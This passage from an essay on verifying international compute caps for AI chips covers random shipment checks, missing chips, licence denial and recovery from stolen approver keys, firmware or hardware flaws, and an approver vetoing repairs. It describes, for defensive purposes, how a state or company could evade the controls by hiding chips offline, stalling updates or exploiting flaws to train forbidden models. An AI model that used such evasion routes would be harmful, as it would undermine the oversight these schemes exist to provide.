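Avellar and Grunewald also suggest selecting chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A chip that is already in another country is unlikely to arrive in time. Inspectors would not have to travel, but embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. An international scheme would need neutral sites instead.

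### When chips go missing

If a government reports that 4,000 chips were on a ship that sank, attestation cannot confirm this, because neither a chip on the seabed nor one running in a secret data centre without a network connection sends attestation reports.

Export controls already face this problem. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip smuggling, is uncertain what proportion of chips reported missing or diverted ended up in China. In late November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped the servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* adds that Nvidia's tracking software cannot identify smuggled stock by itself. American authorities have also hidden trackers in some suspicious shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments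 Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers can show where a shipment went only until someone finds them.

Aarne and Petrie propose denying operating licences to the missing chips in a way that other states can verify. If the chips are lost, the government loses nothing by this. If it has hidden them but not broken their protection, they stop working when their current licences run out. With 90 days left, 4,000 chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or 12% of the cap, compared with about 1.4% under 10-day licences.

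For other states to verify the refusal, each licence has to name the chips it covers and appear in a public log. The refusal does nothing against chips whose licence check no longer works, and a verification-only scheme has no licences to refuse. Other states should therefore also limit cumulative losses. A government that lost 1% of 100,000 chips every year would have 4,000 unaccounted for after four years, enough to reach the cap in about two more years. Once losses passed an agreed number, other states could demand additional inspections or stop supplying replacements.

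### Recovering from three kinds of breach

The estimates below assume 3-of-5 approval, operating licences that last 10 days, and a licence check that still works except where the hardware flaw affects it.

| Breach | Who must act | Time to reach 100,000 chips | What nobody can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief has one approver's key | That approver and three others | About 10 days after they sign | Harm from changes already made with the key |
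| The ruleset firmware has a flaw | The developers and three approvers | About 25 days | Models already trained through the flaw |
| The fixed hardware has a flaw | The manufacturer and the owners | Years, if the chips need replacing | The flawed circuits or boot code |

If an approver's key is stolen, the approver should cancel it at once, using a cancellation notice it signed in advance and stored separately. Chips can safely accept this notice with one signature, because a thief who used it would only disable the stolen key. The approver then searches the public log for anything it did not sign. Three other approvers activate the spare key that the factory stored on every chip, and the licence issuer stops renewing licences for chips that have not recorded the change.

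Until then, the thief still needs two more signatures to change a rule. Under 5-of-5 approval, the other four would need permission to activate the spare without a fifth signature. This would not let them replace an approver who disagreed with them, because the spare belongs to the same approver. A thief with three keys under a 3-of-5 rule can sign a new list of approvers, and only a waiting period or a refusal to renew licences might stop it from taking effect.

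Suppose a firmware flaw makes the ruleset sometimes fail to count operations. Two approvers first switch on the strict temporary ruleset described earlier, and the issuer requires it for all new licences. A company that wants to keep using the flaw can delay adopting the temporary ruleset until its current licences expire. In 10 days, its 100,000 chips could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, roughly a third of the cap.

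Meanwhile, the developers write a repair, and at least three approvers rebuild it from the source code and sign it. This might take 14 days, followed by a one-day trial on 1,000 chips to check that the repair doesn't stop them from working. The issuer then requires the new version, and the last old licences expire 10 days later, on day 25. If the company has 12,500 servers and can restart 500 at a time in half an hour, installing the new version takes about 12.5 hours.

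Inspectors should look most closely at the chips that updated last. If someone has already trained a forbidden model, repairing the chips cannot recall it. Shavit notes that people can copy such a model undetectably and run it on consumer GPUs.

If the flaw is in the hardware, the manufacturer first has to find out whether later firmware can block the attack. If it can, the chips can follow the same timetable as for a firmware flaw. If it cannot, and the flaw exposes the attestation keys, inspectors should stop relying on attestations from that design. They would need more physical inspections and separate monitoring devices, which Baker and colleagues say could be fitted to insecure chips. These devices still need development, so the approvers need to order them before a breach happens.

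Replacing all 100,000 chips would cost $4 billion. Technicians swapping 500 a day would finish in 200 days, but a corrected design might take one to four years to reach the market. If the licence check still works, the approvers could meanwhile license the flawed chips for use only in small clusters. If it does not, they cannot stop the chips remotely and must rely on the owners to hand them over.

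### When an approver blocks the repair

In Aarne and Petrie's worst case, the state that benefits from a flaw is also an approver. For example, approver E could secretly remove the cap from its own chips and then, under 5-of-5 approval, refuse to sign any new ruleset.

The other states need a repair to stop their own companies from using the same flaw. They also need permission to loosen the rules on their own chips to keep up with E, and E's veto blocks both. Aarne and Petrie fear that these states might take drastic, destabilising action to prevent such a concentration of power.

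Since major states are likely to demand a veto, one compromise would be to suspend a state's veto after a proven breach. Chips would accept a change signed by all five approving states, or by four of them and an independent inspectorate. The inspectorate would sign only if it had found a breach or the fifth state had refused an inspection. This is easy to build because the chip only has to check one more key. But the fifth state would dispute the evidence, and the other four might pressure the inspectorate to act against an innocent state.

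All five could also sign a release in advance, an update that lifts the cap and that any three of them could activate. Suppose E has 100,000 unrestricted chips, and the others discover the breach after 30 days and activate the release a week later. By then, E could have performed about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. If the others instead had to spend six months finding their own way round the cap, E could have performed about 7.3 × 10^26.

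The release also makes cheating less attractive, because E can expect only a short lead. This gives binding rules one of the advantages of verification, but it lets any three approvers end the cap whenever they like. Requiring four signatures and limiting the release to 60 days would reduce that danger.

The others could also put pressure on E outside the scheme by imposing sanctions or by no longer selling it chips and spare parts. If E depended on them for licences and its bypass had left the licence check intact, they could stop its chips within days. None of this would have much immediate effect on a state that makes its own chips and issues its own licences, which is also the kind of state most likely to demand a veto.

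If major states insist on a veto, the release looks like the best of these responses, because they can agree to it before anyone knows who will need it. Without the release or a similar way out, an agreement based on verification alone would be safer. Rollback protection would reject a release written for an older firmware version, so the approvers would have to sign a new one with every update. If an approver signed the update but not the release, the others would have reason to inspect its chips.
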